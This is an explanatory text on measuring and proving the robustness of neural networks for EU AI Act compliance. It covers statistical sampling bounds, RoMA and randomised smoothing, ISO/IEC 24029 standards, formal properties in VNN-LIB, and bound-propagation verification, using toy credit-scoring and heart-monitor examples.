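Testing with randomly drawn inputs, unlike an attack, lets the tester calculate how likely a system with a given failure rate is to show no failures. Suppose the system fails on an unknown share *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and the tester draws *n* of these inputs independently at random. Each input has a probability of 1 − *p* of causing no failure, so the probability that all *n* cause no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

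If *p* is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely. The tester chooses a small probability α, such as 0.05, and rules out every failure rate at which a clean run would have a lower probability than α. The highest rate that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α

and therefore

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The tester can then state with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is at most this value. For α = 0.05 and *n* = 3,000, the limit is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000 inputs. At 95% confidence, the limit is nearly equal to 3/*n*, which is easier to remember.

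| Failure rate to be ruled out | Clean samples at 95% confidence | Clean samples at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Above one in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

To keep the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester who sees one failure needs about 4,740 samples instead of 2,995. Similar calculations work for larger numbers of failures. In the earlier income test, 20 of 10,000 decisions flipped, which gives an upper limit of about 0.29% at 95% confidence. The credit model therefore meets its threshold of 0.5% on either reading of Article 9.

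Manufacturers have long used this kind of reasoning to accept or reject batches of goods. ISO's draft technical report *Sampling-based conformity assessment* extends it to AI classifiers by treating each classified object as a product, which is defective if the classification is wrong. The draft does not cover inspection errors, which could matter a great deal for the credit model because nobody can check its refusals.

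The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular model has an acceptably low failure rate. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 samples without a failure. If a provider tests 20 such models on fresh samples and reports only the one that passes, the stated confidence no longer holds. The same applies if the provider keeps adding samples until the result looks good, so the simple formula requires the provider to fix the number of samples in advance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses wider intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

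### Independent samples from the conditions of use

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, so the tester has to decide what counts as one sample before counting them. Suppose the manufacturer of the heart monitor tests 3,000 heartbeats, 100 from each of 30 patients. A patient's unusual heart rhythm could cause the network to misread all 100 beats. In the extreme case, where all beats from one patient pass or fail together, the test has only 30 independent samples. If it finds no errors, the upper bound on the share of patients for whom the monitor fails is then 9.5%, not 0.1%.

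It also assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, meaning that each kind of input is as frequent in the test as it will be later. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how an object detector performed when this assumption failed. They set the detector's confidence threshold by a statistical method that keeps the average share of missed objects at or below 20%, provided that new images resemble those used to set the threshold. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. This result is easier to interpret than the comparison by Mahin and colleagues because the day and night images came from the same dataset.

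Taylor and colleagues could restore the limit on misses by setting separate thresholds for night images, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The new guarantee was statistically correct, but so many false alarms probably made the detector useless for driving. A limit on misses in the technical file is therefore of little use unless the provider also reports false alarms. The heart monitor, for example, could catch every dangerous rhythm by sounding its alarm all the time.

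For the credit model, a recession would break the same assumption, and monitoring after sale would have to detect that.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure in which the provider would no longer choose the acceptable failure rate.

In the first stage, a competent authority publicly sets the maximum failure probability and the range of input changes the system must tolerate. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society accepts in exchange for mobility. In the second stage, the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes if this bound does not exceed the authority's maximum. The tools need only inputs and the model's confidence scores, so an outside body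 could repeat the test without seeing the weights.

RoMA examines one input at a time, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It generates many random variations of the input within the permitted range and, for each one, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if not, transforms them to fit one. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs from one category and averages the results. It adds a margin for sampling error based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

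The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures that did not occur in the sample, which simple counting cannot do. The estimate is accurate only if the curve fits well at its far end. A few thousand variations provide little data beyond three or four standard deviations from the average, while a failure rate of one in a billion lies about six away, so a good fit near the average does not establish that the curve is accurate that far out.

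The supporting experiments come from earlier work. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 units each, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44%, compared with 94.61% from an exhaustive count. The scores in that experiment often failed the check for a normal distribution, so Levy and Perl accept that the result, though accurate, carries no formal guarantee.

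Their case study of an automatic emergency brake works through the procedure without measuring a real system. It takes a limit of one failure per billion operating hours from aviation. Agreement to within 1% on small networks is useful evidence for failure rates of several per cent, but hardly supports a claim about one in a billion. The case study also compares a rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

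The number of samples is a further obstacle. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)). To shrink it to one in a billion at 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images per second. With the formula for a clean run, 4.6 billion samples are enough for the same limit, because the formula takes into account that no failure occurred. For 32 samples at 95% confidence, *ApproxBrain* (2026) calculates a Hoeffding margin of 21.6 percentage points, whereas a clean run of the same size limits the failure rate to 8.9%.

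The margin does not cover errors in the fitted curves either. If RoMA underestimates the risk for every image, drawing more images makes the average more precise but does not remove this error. Since gRoMA starts from correctly classified images, its result leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses even in an undisturbed image.

Levy and Perl argue that such a certificate could serve as evidence for Articles 9 and 15. The case for Article 9 is fairly strong, because the article requires probabilistic thresholds set in advance. For moderate failure rates, a provider could use the tools today and put the result in its technical file. The Act does not create an authority to carry out the first stage for each use, but a harmonised standard or a common specification could set the limits instead.

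For Article 15, the certificate could support a claim about accidental faults. It does not cover deliberate attacks, which Levy and Perl exclude from its scope, since RoMA measures random changes. They also let the developer narrow the range of input changes if the scores do not follow a normal distribution. A credit model might then receive a certificate for income errors of 5% when the authority had asked for 10%. Levy and Perl want the uncertified part clearly marked, and an authority that accepts less than it asked for would have to explain why.

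### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it gives a guarantee against deliberate changes to an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the method for this purpose in 2019. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this new classifier, not to the original network.

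Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each number in the input. From the votes, the tester calculates a lower limit *p* for the probability that the network gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

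The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of an input largely overlap with those of a slightly altered input, so the network's average answer cannot change abruptly. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers the probability of the majority answer from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a change of 0.25 could lower it from 99% to no less than 91%. A change of 0.58 could lower it to 50%, and another answer might win.

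The method needs no knowledge of the network's structure, so it works for large models, but it requires many runs. The formula for clean runs also applies here, with disagreement counted as failure. To establish a lower limit of 99% with an error probability of 0.1%, the tester needs at least 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would grow only from 0.58 to about 0.95. The product also has to vote over noisy copies when in use, because the guarantee does not apply to the network without the noise.

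The error probability applies to each certificate. If a provider certifies 10,000 inputs with an error probability of 0.1% each, up to ten certificates may be wrong on average. The provider can reduce the probability by using more copies, but not to zero. Randomised smoothing falls between ordinary sampling and proof because the radius follows from a theorem and covers every change within it, but the value of *p* comes from a sample.

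The radius can be small in practical terms. Five seconds of heart signal at 500 measurements per second gives 2,500 numbers in millivolts. The main peak of a heartbeat is often about 1 millivolt high, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 millivolts is strong. The manufacturer would probably have to train the network on noisy signals for it to recognise anything. A faint hum that shifts each measurement by 0.01 millivolts has a total size of 0.5, just within the radius of 0.58. If shivering shifts each measurement by 0.1 millivolts, the total size is 5, far outside the radius. More noise would increase the radius but also hide more of the heartbeat.

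### The draft standard on statistical methods

The first part of ISO's 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, an overview (ISO, 2021), already listed statistical methods. The draft third part, 24029-3, turns them into a procedure with requirements. The provider must describe the intended domain and the disturbances within it, set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. It must test each disturbance separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. For the heart monitor, this would mean testing electrical hum and shivering separately, and then together, as when a patient shivers next to a humming pump.

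The draft offers three measures with a pass mark:

- the drop in performance between normal and disturbed data, as in the study of detectors in bad weather;
- the share of individual tests that fail, such as the share of lending decisions that flip when the income is slightly wrong;
- the estimated probability that a random disturbance causes a failure, which is also what RoMA calculates.

It describes two further measures, based on the geometry of the model's outputs and of its decision boundaries, but recommends them only for comparing models. Tests that compare a model's answers before and after a change do not require correct labels, so a lender can count flipped decisions without knowing which applicants would have repaid.

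Under the draft, if the manufacturer moves the network from a large computer to the monitor's small chip, which calculates with fewer digits, it must also take the effect on robustness into account. During use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and test them against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

Like Article 9, the draft sets no numerical thresholds, confidence level or minimum sample size. It describes statistical methods for estimating failure probabilities as "not sound", in contrast to formal methods that can guarantee a property.

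The enquiry among ISO's members ended by 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian record for ISO/IEC 24029-3. In late June, ISO still listed the draft at the enquiry stage. The text may change before publication.

### Whole systems, rare failures and attackers

The number of samples needed depends on the failure-rate limit and the confidence required, not on the size of the model. For a limit of 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 samples without a failure, whether the network has two units or billions of weights. Tests can also cover the system around the network. The manufacturer of the heart monitor can feed recorded signals into the finished device and check whether the loudspeaker sounds in time, which tests the filter, the network and the alarm together.

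The result is an average, and the estimate for a small group can be much less certain. Suppose 60 of 3,000 patients in a clean test run have pacemakers. The limit is 0.1% for all patients but 4.9% for these 60. The manufacturer could instead recruit 3,000 patients with pacemakers, although a hospital may not have that many.

Rare failures take many test runs to measure for the same reason. Ray and Thakkar describe a safety program in which a fault can occur only when an input is 50 or higher, which happens about once in 176 runs. Sampling all inputs would therefore spend most runs on cases that cannot fail. Their tool first proves that the program is safe for every input below 50 and then samples only the rest. In their experiments with such faults, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, the tool works on ordinary programs with simple whole-number arithmetic,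 and neural networks seldom have a simple threshold that separates safe inputs from the rest.

An attacker can make the failure rate in use much higher than the rate measured in random tests. Suppose one in ten million combinations of income, debts and loan amount leads the credit model to approve a loan that it should refuse. A random test of 3,000 applications has a 0.03% chance of including such a combination. A fraudster who finds one can submit it every day, so the failure rate then depends on the fraudster rather than on the distribution that the provider sampled. The provider can search for such combinations with the attacks described above, but an unsuccessful search does not rule them out unless it covers every combination the system accepts.

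## Stating a robustness requirement as a property that can be proved

A proof covers every input in a defined set, so it can rule out failures on rare combinations that an unsuccessful attack may have missed. Someone must first define that set and state exactly which outputs are acceptable. Article 15 does neither, and Bollig (2025) observes in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI* that even technical standards rarely contain formal definitions.

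### From "as resilient as possible" to a formula

To prove anything that bears on Article 15, a provider has to replace "errors" with particular changes to particular inputs, and "resilient" with a condition on the output. These are the "robustness to what" and "robustness of what" from the debate on standards. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual general form of a property. It consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and the verifier has to establish that

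for every input *x*: if P(*x*), then Q(*f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the function that the network computes. In the first proof about the toy credit model, P was "an income between €31,500 and €38,500 and one missed payment", and Q was "a score above zero".

The best-known property of this form is local robustness. It starts from one known input *x* and requires the model to give the same class to every input near it:

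for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε: class(*x*′) = class(*x*).

The double bars stand for a distance, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. The inputs within that distance of *x* form the perturbation set, which researchers call a ball around *x*.

The formula does not require class(*x*) to be correct. The property holds even if the credit model wrongly refuses an applicant, as long as it would also refuse everyone similar. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which they can guarantee robustness over the whole perturbation set.

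### What epsilon means for a picture and for a loan application

The size of a change depends on how one measures it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes four common measures. The table applies them to two changes in a 28-by-28-pixel picture, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Distance | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.05 | One pixel turns from black to white |
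|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 784 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of all changes | 39.2 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.4 | 1 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.05 | 1 |

Researchers mostly use L∞. With ε = 0.05, each pixel may change by up to about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. A proof for this set covers faint noise over the whole picture but not a single dead pixel in the camera. If the proof uses L0 with ε = 1 instead, it covers the dead pixel but no longer the noise.

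The columns in a row of personal data have different units, so a single ε makes little sense. Suppose both inputs of the toy model can change by up to ε for the applicant with an income of €35,000 and one missed payment. In the worst case, income is lower and missed payments are higher, and the score is 1.5 − 5ε. The bank therefore lends as long as ε is below 0.3, which corresponds to an income error of €3,000 and an error of 0.3 missed payments, although missed payments are always whole numbers. If the provider recorded income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the same ε would permit an income error of only €300.

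A more sensible perturbation set has a separate limit for each column and keeps counts as whole numbers. For example, it might allow income to vary by up to 10% and add at most one missed payment. The applicant above fails this test, as the duplicate entry already showed. An applicant with €70,000 and one missed payment passes, because even €63,000 and two missed payments give a score of 0.3. Some columns, such as occupation, have no natural distance, so the provider has to list which entries a clerk could plausibly confuse.

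### Four other properties that bear on the Act

**Bounded change of output.** A company that sells credit scores to several banks may not know where each bank draws the line, so it cannot promise that a decision will stay the same. It can promise that the score will move only a little. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness this way:

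for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε: ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ.

The property is that a change of at most ε in the input changes the output by at most δ. For the applicant who earns €35,000, a 10% error in income changes the toy score by at most 0.35.

**Monotonicity.** A better repayment record should never lower a credit score. If *m*(*x*) is the number of missed payments in application *x*, the property is

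for every *x* and *x*′ that differ only in missed payments: if *m*(*x*′) ≤ *m*(*x*), then *s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*).

The toy model satisfies this property because fewer missed payments can only raise the first unit and lower the second, which counts against the applicant. The proof uses no ε and covers every possible pair of applications.

**Independence from a protected attribute.** Bollig asks of a network that screens job applications whether its classification is independent of sensitive features. For an attribute such as sex, the formula is

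for every *x* and *x*′ that differ only in that attribute: class(*x*′) = class(*x*).

Any model that does not receive the attribute as an input satisfies this property automatically, even if it uses a postcode or a first name as a substitute. The property also does not guarantee that men and women receive loans at the same rate, which *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues calls group fairness. Group fairness depends on who applies, so a lender has to measure it on data.

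**Safe outputs over a region.** Here the provider chooses a whole region R of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs:

for every *x* in R: *f*(*x*) is in S.

For the toy model, R could contain everyone with three or more missed payments and an income of up to €100,000, and S could be "refuse". This property is true, but it becomes false if the provider raises the income limit in R to €110,000, because the model lends to someone with that income and three missed payments. The provider then has to decide whether the model or the rule is wrong.

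### The method in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), sets out three steps. The user describes the network in a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviours, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. The standard sorts requirements into four classes.

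| Class | Question | What the user has to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same over a domain? | The domain, the output values and the property expected | Income errors of up to 10% do not change the lending decision |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | The domain and the thresholds | The same errors move the score by at most 0.35 |
| Relevance | Do the inputs affect the output in the expected order of importance? | Preferably the domain and the expected order, or a way to judge the result | Missed payments count for more than the applicant's postcode |
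| Reachability | Can a system that acts repeatedly reach a certain state? | The starting states and a model of the surroundings | An automatic drug pump never lowers blood pressure below a limit |

Local robustness is a stability property, and bounded change is a sensitivity property. ISO/IEC recommends stability for decisions such as classification, and sensitivity for networks that estimate a quantity. A user can also look for the largest domain over which the output stays the same, instead of checking stability over a given domain.

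Relevance is the least settled of the four. Two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, so experts may disagree about a result, and the standard suggests that they could vote. Reachability matters when a system's outputs change its later inputs. It would seldom matter for a heart monitor that only sounds an alarm, but it would for a pump, because each dose changes the next measurement. If the surroundings are partly random, the user calculates the probability of reaching a given state.

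Monotonicity and independence are not among the four classes, but the standard describes its list as incomplete, so a provider can add them.

The user also has to supply most of the content. The standard requires clearly defined attributes for the domain but gives no default ε, threshold or list of disturbances. It also assumes that the developer already knows the expected output from another source. An examiner can at least see what size of income error a lender chose, because the lender has to specify the domain. The standard requires comparisons between networks to use the same task, domain and objective.

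*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European committee helped prepare the standard, but that it had not been adopted as a European standard by late 2025.

### Writing the property for a verifier

Most verifiers read properties in a common format called VNN-LIB. The network itself is in a separate file, usually in the exchange format ONNX. Apart from its opening version line, a query for the proof about the applicant with about €35,000 could look like this:

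```
(declare-network credit
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 3.15))
(assert (<= X[0] 3.85))
(assert (== X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The first three assertions describe the permitted inputs. The last asserts that the score is at or below zero, which is the opposite of what the provider wants to prove. The verifier searches for an input that meets all four conditions. If none exists, it has proved the property, and if it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If the provider forgets to reverse the last assertion, the verifier instead checks whether the bank would lend to at least one applicant in the range.

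The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so users could not state monotonicity or independence without first merging two copies of the network into one file. It also had no exact definition of its grammar or meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues mention that a robustness property for a small image fits on one line as a formula but took about two thousand lines in VNN-LIB, which makes mistakes hard to spot.

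Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard appeared on 14 December 2025 (Daggitt 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). A query can now refer to several networks and declare that two of them are identical, which is needed to express monotonicity (Roy, Antony and colleagues 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). It can also compare two networks with the same structure but different weights. The manufacturer of the heart monitor could use this to check whether a retrained network still agrees with the assessed one near a given signal.

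The word "real" in the query also matters to an examiner. Computers round their results, but many verifiers assume the network calculates with exact numbers, so a proof may not hold for the software that the bank runs. Version 2.0 requires the user either to accept this risk explicitly by writing "real" or to name the computer's own number format. ONNX remains a weak point because it has no exact mathematical definition. A working group formed in 2024 is writing one for part of the format, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

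### Why a small ball is often the wrong set

The main objection to local robustness is that real disturbances rarely fit inside a small ball. If fog mixes every pixel of a street picture with 30% white, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.3, six times the ε of 0.05 used above. A larger ball does not solve this, because it also contains pictures in which objects have disappeared. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 0.2 and the road behind has 0.6, changing each pixel by 0.2 makes both 0.4, and the pedestrian can no longer be seen. A ball with ε = 0.3 contains this picture as well as the foggy one, and no network could classify both correctly.

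Changes in population fit even less well, because new patients are not altered versions of old ones. Tamponi and colleagues compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. The first, for kidney cancer, was tested against adversarial attacks, which can be described as a ball of radius ε around each image. The second was trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones, and no ε describes the difference between those two groups of patients.

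The other half of the objection is that a local proof covers only the neighbourhood of the input checked. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar pictures were clearly more than 0.05 apart in L∞ distance, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the 2021 benchmarks for verifiers. Proofs around all the training pictures would therefore have covered none of the test pictures. In one case, an adversarial example lay closer to a training picture than a genuine test picture of the same digit did, so no correct proof around that training picture could have covered the test picture.

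This is strong evidence against treating proofs around training data as a guarantee for new inputs. It is a weaker objection to certified accuracy, which uses local proofs on a test sample to estimate how often the model will be robust on new inputs. That estimate has the usual limits of sampling and covers only small changes to an input.

Researchers use small balls largely because they lack a better option. A property should cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition.

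### Perturbation sets that follow the disturbance

One reply is to describe the disturbance itself instead of limiting the change in each pixel. The simple fog above has one adjustable number, its density *t*, and the property becomes

for every *t* between 0 and 0.3: class((1 − *t*)*x* + *t*) = class(*x*).

This set contains the foggy pictures but not the one in which the pedestrian vanished. The ISO/IEC 24029-2 example of rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees works the same way, with the angle as the adjustable number.

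For simple disturbances, this approach works with existing tools. The 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, included a benchmark that expressed bias fields as an ordinary L∞ property. Bias fields are smooth changes in brightness across a picture, which medical scanners can produce. However, the proof is only as realistic as the formula. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a formula with a single density for the whole picture does not capture this. For the heart monitor, electrical hum is easy to write as a wave with a limited height and a known frequency, but nobody has an equally simple formula for shivering.

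### Disturbances learned from data

Where no formula exists, a generative model may be able to learn the disturbance from examples. Such a model G takes a picture *x* and a few control numbers *z* and produces a changed picture, for instance the same street in the rain. The property is then

for every *z* with ‖*z*‖ ≤ *r*: class(G(*x*, *z*)) = class(*x*),

where *r* limits how far the control numbers may move. Dolcetti and colleagues describe a related approach in which researchers trained a generative model to turn the state of a system into plausible pictures of it, and then obtained guarantees for the pictures that the model can produce.

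The guarantee covers only pictures the generative model can produce, not real rain. If the model never learned to draw headlights reflected on a wet road, the proof does not cover them. The verifier also has to analyse the generative model together with the network being verified, which makes the proof harder. Nobody can prove that the generated pictures are realistic, so people have to inspect them. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses generative models to produce test pictures from written requirements, and it relied on visual inspection of random samples because no precise definition of a correct picture existed. Its approach is for testing and is closer to practical use than proofs over learned disturbances.

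Geng and colleagues propose a different kind of set, defined by the network's internal behaviour. For a given input, each unit is either active or at zero, and most pictures of the same digit produce a similar pattern of active and inactive units. They recorded this pattern for the digit 1 and proved that the network classifies every input with the pattern as a 1. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%.

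Their networks were small, and on the more varied pictures of CIFAR-10 they combined the patterns with balls around individual inputs, with mixed results. The idea is also somewhat circular, because the property describes what the network does with inputs that it processes in its typical way and can't establish that such an input really shows a 1. A product could still use the property in operation by passing any input that doesn't fit a verified pattern to a person.

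### Properties that cover every input

Global properties do not require choosing data points, and they work best when a network has few inputs, each with a clear meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system of neural networks that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network receives five measurements, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it. The third requires that the network not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers have proved safety properties of this kind, and ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in the field.

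Credit scoring is more like ACAS Xu than image recognition, because an application may have only ten or twenty fields and a loan officer can say what each one means. Monotonicity and safe regions could therefore realistically be proved. The proofs would remain valid in a recession because they cover every possible applicant, but they would not show that the scores still predict who will repay.

Five seconds of the heart monitor's signal contain 2,500 numbers, and a cardiologist cannot interpret any one of them alone. The manufacturer could instead train a network on a few measured features, such as the heart rate and the width of each peak. Global properties would then be easy to state, but the proof would not cover the program that extracts the features from the signal. If a patient's shivering made that program count too many beats, the network could respond correctly to a wrong heart rate.

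Robustness has no simple global version. If any two similar applicants had to receive the same decision, the bank could never approve some applicants and refuse others, because two applicants on opposite sides of the cutoff can differ by only one cent. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker property that allows the class to change near the cutoff. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that applies a similar idea to each output. The program calculates a limit on how quickly the gap between two classes' scores can close as the input changes, and certifies an output only if the gap is wide enough, regardless of which input produced it.

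In the toy model, an income error of €10,000 changes the score by at most 1. A score of 0.3 is therefore safe against any income error below €3,000, for any applicant. The bank could run this check on every decision and send the uncertain cases to a loan officer. The guarantee would then no longer depend on which applicants the provider chose to examine. For larger networks, the calculated limit on the score change may be much too high, which would leave many robust outputs uncertified.

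### Who should choose the perturbation set

A property can be true but useless, as when the toy model's provider proves that nobody with an income below €100,000 receives a score above 1,000, which helps no applicant. *AutoSpec* (2024), a method that generates properties automatically, therefore evaluates them by how many real data points they cover and whether the correct answers satisfy them. An examiner could usefully apply the same two criteria to any property in a technical file.

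They do not settle how large ε should be. Suppose a lender finds that 2% of its recorded incomes are wrong by more than 10%. If it handles 100,000 applications a year, a proof for errors of up to 10% does not cover 2,000 of the applicants. The lender could extend the set to 20%, but then the proof would fail for more people near the approval threshold. At 50% the property would be wrong, because an applicant with €40,000 would have to receive the same decision as someone with €20,000 and someone with €60,000. The choice of ε cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does and what it costs to prevent one, which is the same judgement about acceptable risk that Article 9 requires.

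The provider makes this judgement today. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a rule for a related choice, the share of robustness checks that a system must pass:

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated loss).

If a provider claims 97% in its technical documentation and tolerates a loss of 3 percentage points, the system needs 94%, or 95% if that is the minimum for the sector. The rule makes the provider's choice visible and easy to check. But a provider that claims only 90% would need just 87% without a sector minimum, so most of the protection comes from that minimum. A provider could also raise its rate by choosing a smaller ε, so a minimum perturbation set is needed too.

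As with tests, a sector standard could set that minimum, for example from measurements of how much hum hospital pumps add to a heart signal. Tamponi and colleagues suggest that each field have a list of its disturbances and their causes, with a shared collection of tests that providers can add to. Such a list would also show which disturbances nobody can yet express as a formula.

There is a good case for a public authority to set the minimum share of applicants who must have a guarantee, for example through the Commission's power to adopt common specifications. Measurements alone do not determine that share, and the companies that write most of a standard do not bear the risk of going without a guarantee. Whoever sets the minimum, the provider would still have to justify it for its own product, since a bank that lends mainly to seasonal workers will have far more incorrect income figures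 than the average lender.

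## How robustness is proved, and how large a model can be

Once a provider has chosen a perturbation set and a condition on the output, it needs a program, called a verifier, that can check the condition for every input in the set. Verifiers do this by calculating with ranges and formulas instead of single numbers. A credit model with two units shows how this works and why a verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

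### One loan application and three calculations

The model has two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, income *x*₁ and repayment record *x*₂. It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5

and the bank lends if the score *y* is above 0. A high income helps only up to the level of the repayment record, because the second unit subtracts any excess. An applicant with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4 has *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the bank lends. The provider wants to prove that the bank would still lend if each input were wrong by up to 0.14. Income then lies between 0.46 and 0.74, and the repayment record between 0.26 and 0.54.

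The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

- *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 and 0.74 + 0.54 = 1.28, and so does *h*₁.
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 and 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.48.
- *y* is at least 0.72 − 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.26.

The lower bound is negative, so the method does not prove robustness, but it has not found a counterexample either. The bound combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires an income of 0.46, with the highest *h*₂, which requires an income of 0.74, and no applicant has both incomes.

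Linear relaxation avoids part of this error by keeping formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first unit is always active, so *h*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. The second may be active or at zero. Its graph is flat up to *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0 and then rises, and a straight line between the two ends of the range never runs below it. Therefore

*h*₂ ≤ (0.48/0.56) × (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.08).

The fraction is 6/7. Putting this limit into the score gives

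*y* ≥ (1/7)*x*₁ + (13/7)*x*₂ − 0.5686.

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are lowest. At *x*₁ = 0.46 and *x*₂ = 0.26, it is 0.0657 + 0.4829 − 0.5686 = −0.02. This is much closer to the true value but still doesn't settle whether the property holds.

The remaining error comes from the straight line, so the verifier removes it by splitting the problem on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the score is 2*x*₂ − 0.5, which is at least 2 × 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.02.
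- If *x*₁ is below *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.

Every applicant in the set falls into one of the two cases, and the score is positive in both, so the property is proved.

The property is false with errors of up to 0.16. The repayment record can then fall to 0.24, and an applicant with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.24 has *h*₁ = 0.84, *h*₂ = 0.36 and a score of −0.02. The table shows each method's results for this applicant.

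| Method | Lower bound for errors up to 0.14 | Proves the property for errors up to |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.26 | just under 0.075 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.02 | just under 0.133 |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 0.02 | just under 0.15, the true limit |

A provider that used only interval arithmetic might therefore report half the model's actual robustness. If a technical file describes a property as "not verified", an examiner should ask whether the verifier found a counterexample or stopped without reaching a result.

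### Bound propagation and abstract interpretation

Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are both forms of bound propagation, which passes limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer, using rules that never leave out a possible output. Abstract interpretation, a theory first developed for ordinary programs, generalizes this requirement. The user chooses a kind of shape to represent sets of values, and each operation in the network needs a rule that gives a shape containing everything the operation can produce. If the final shape contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds.

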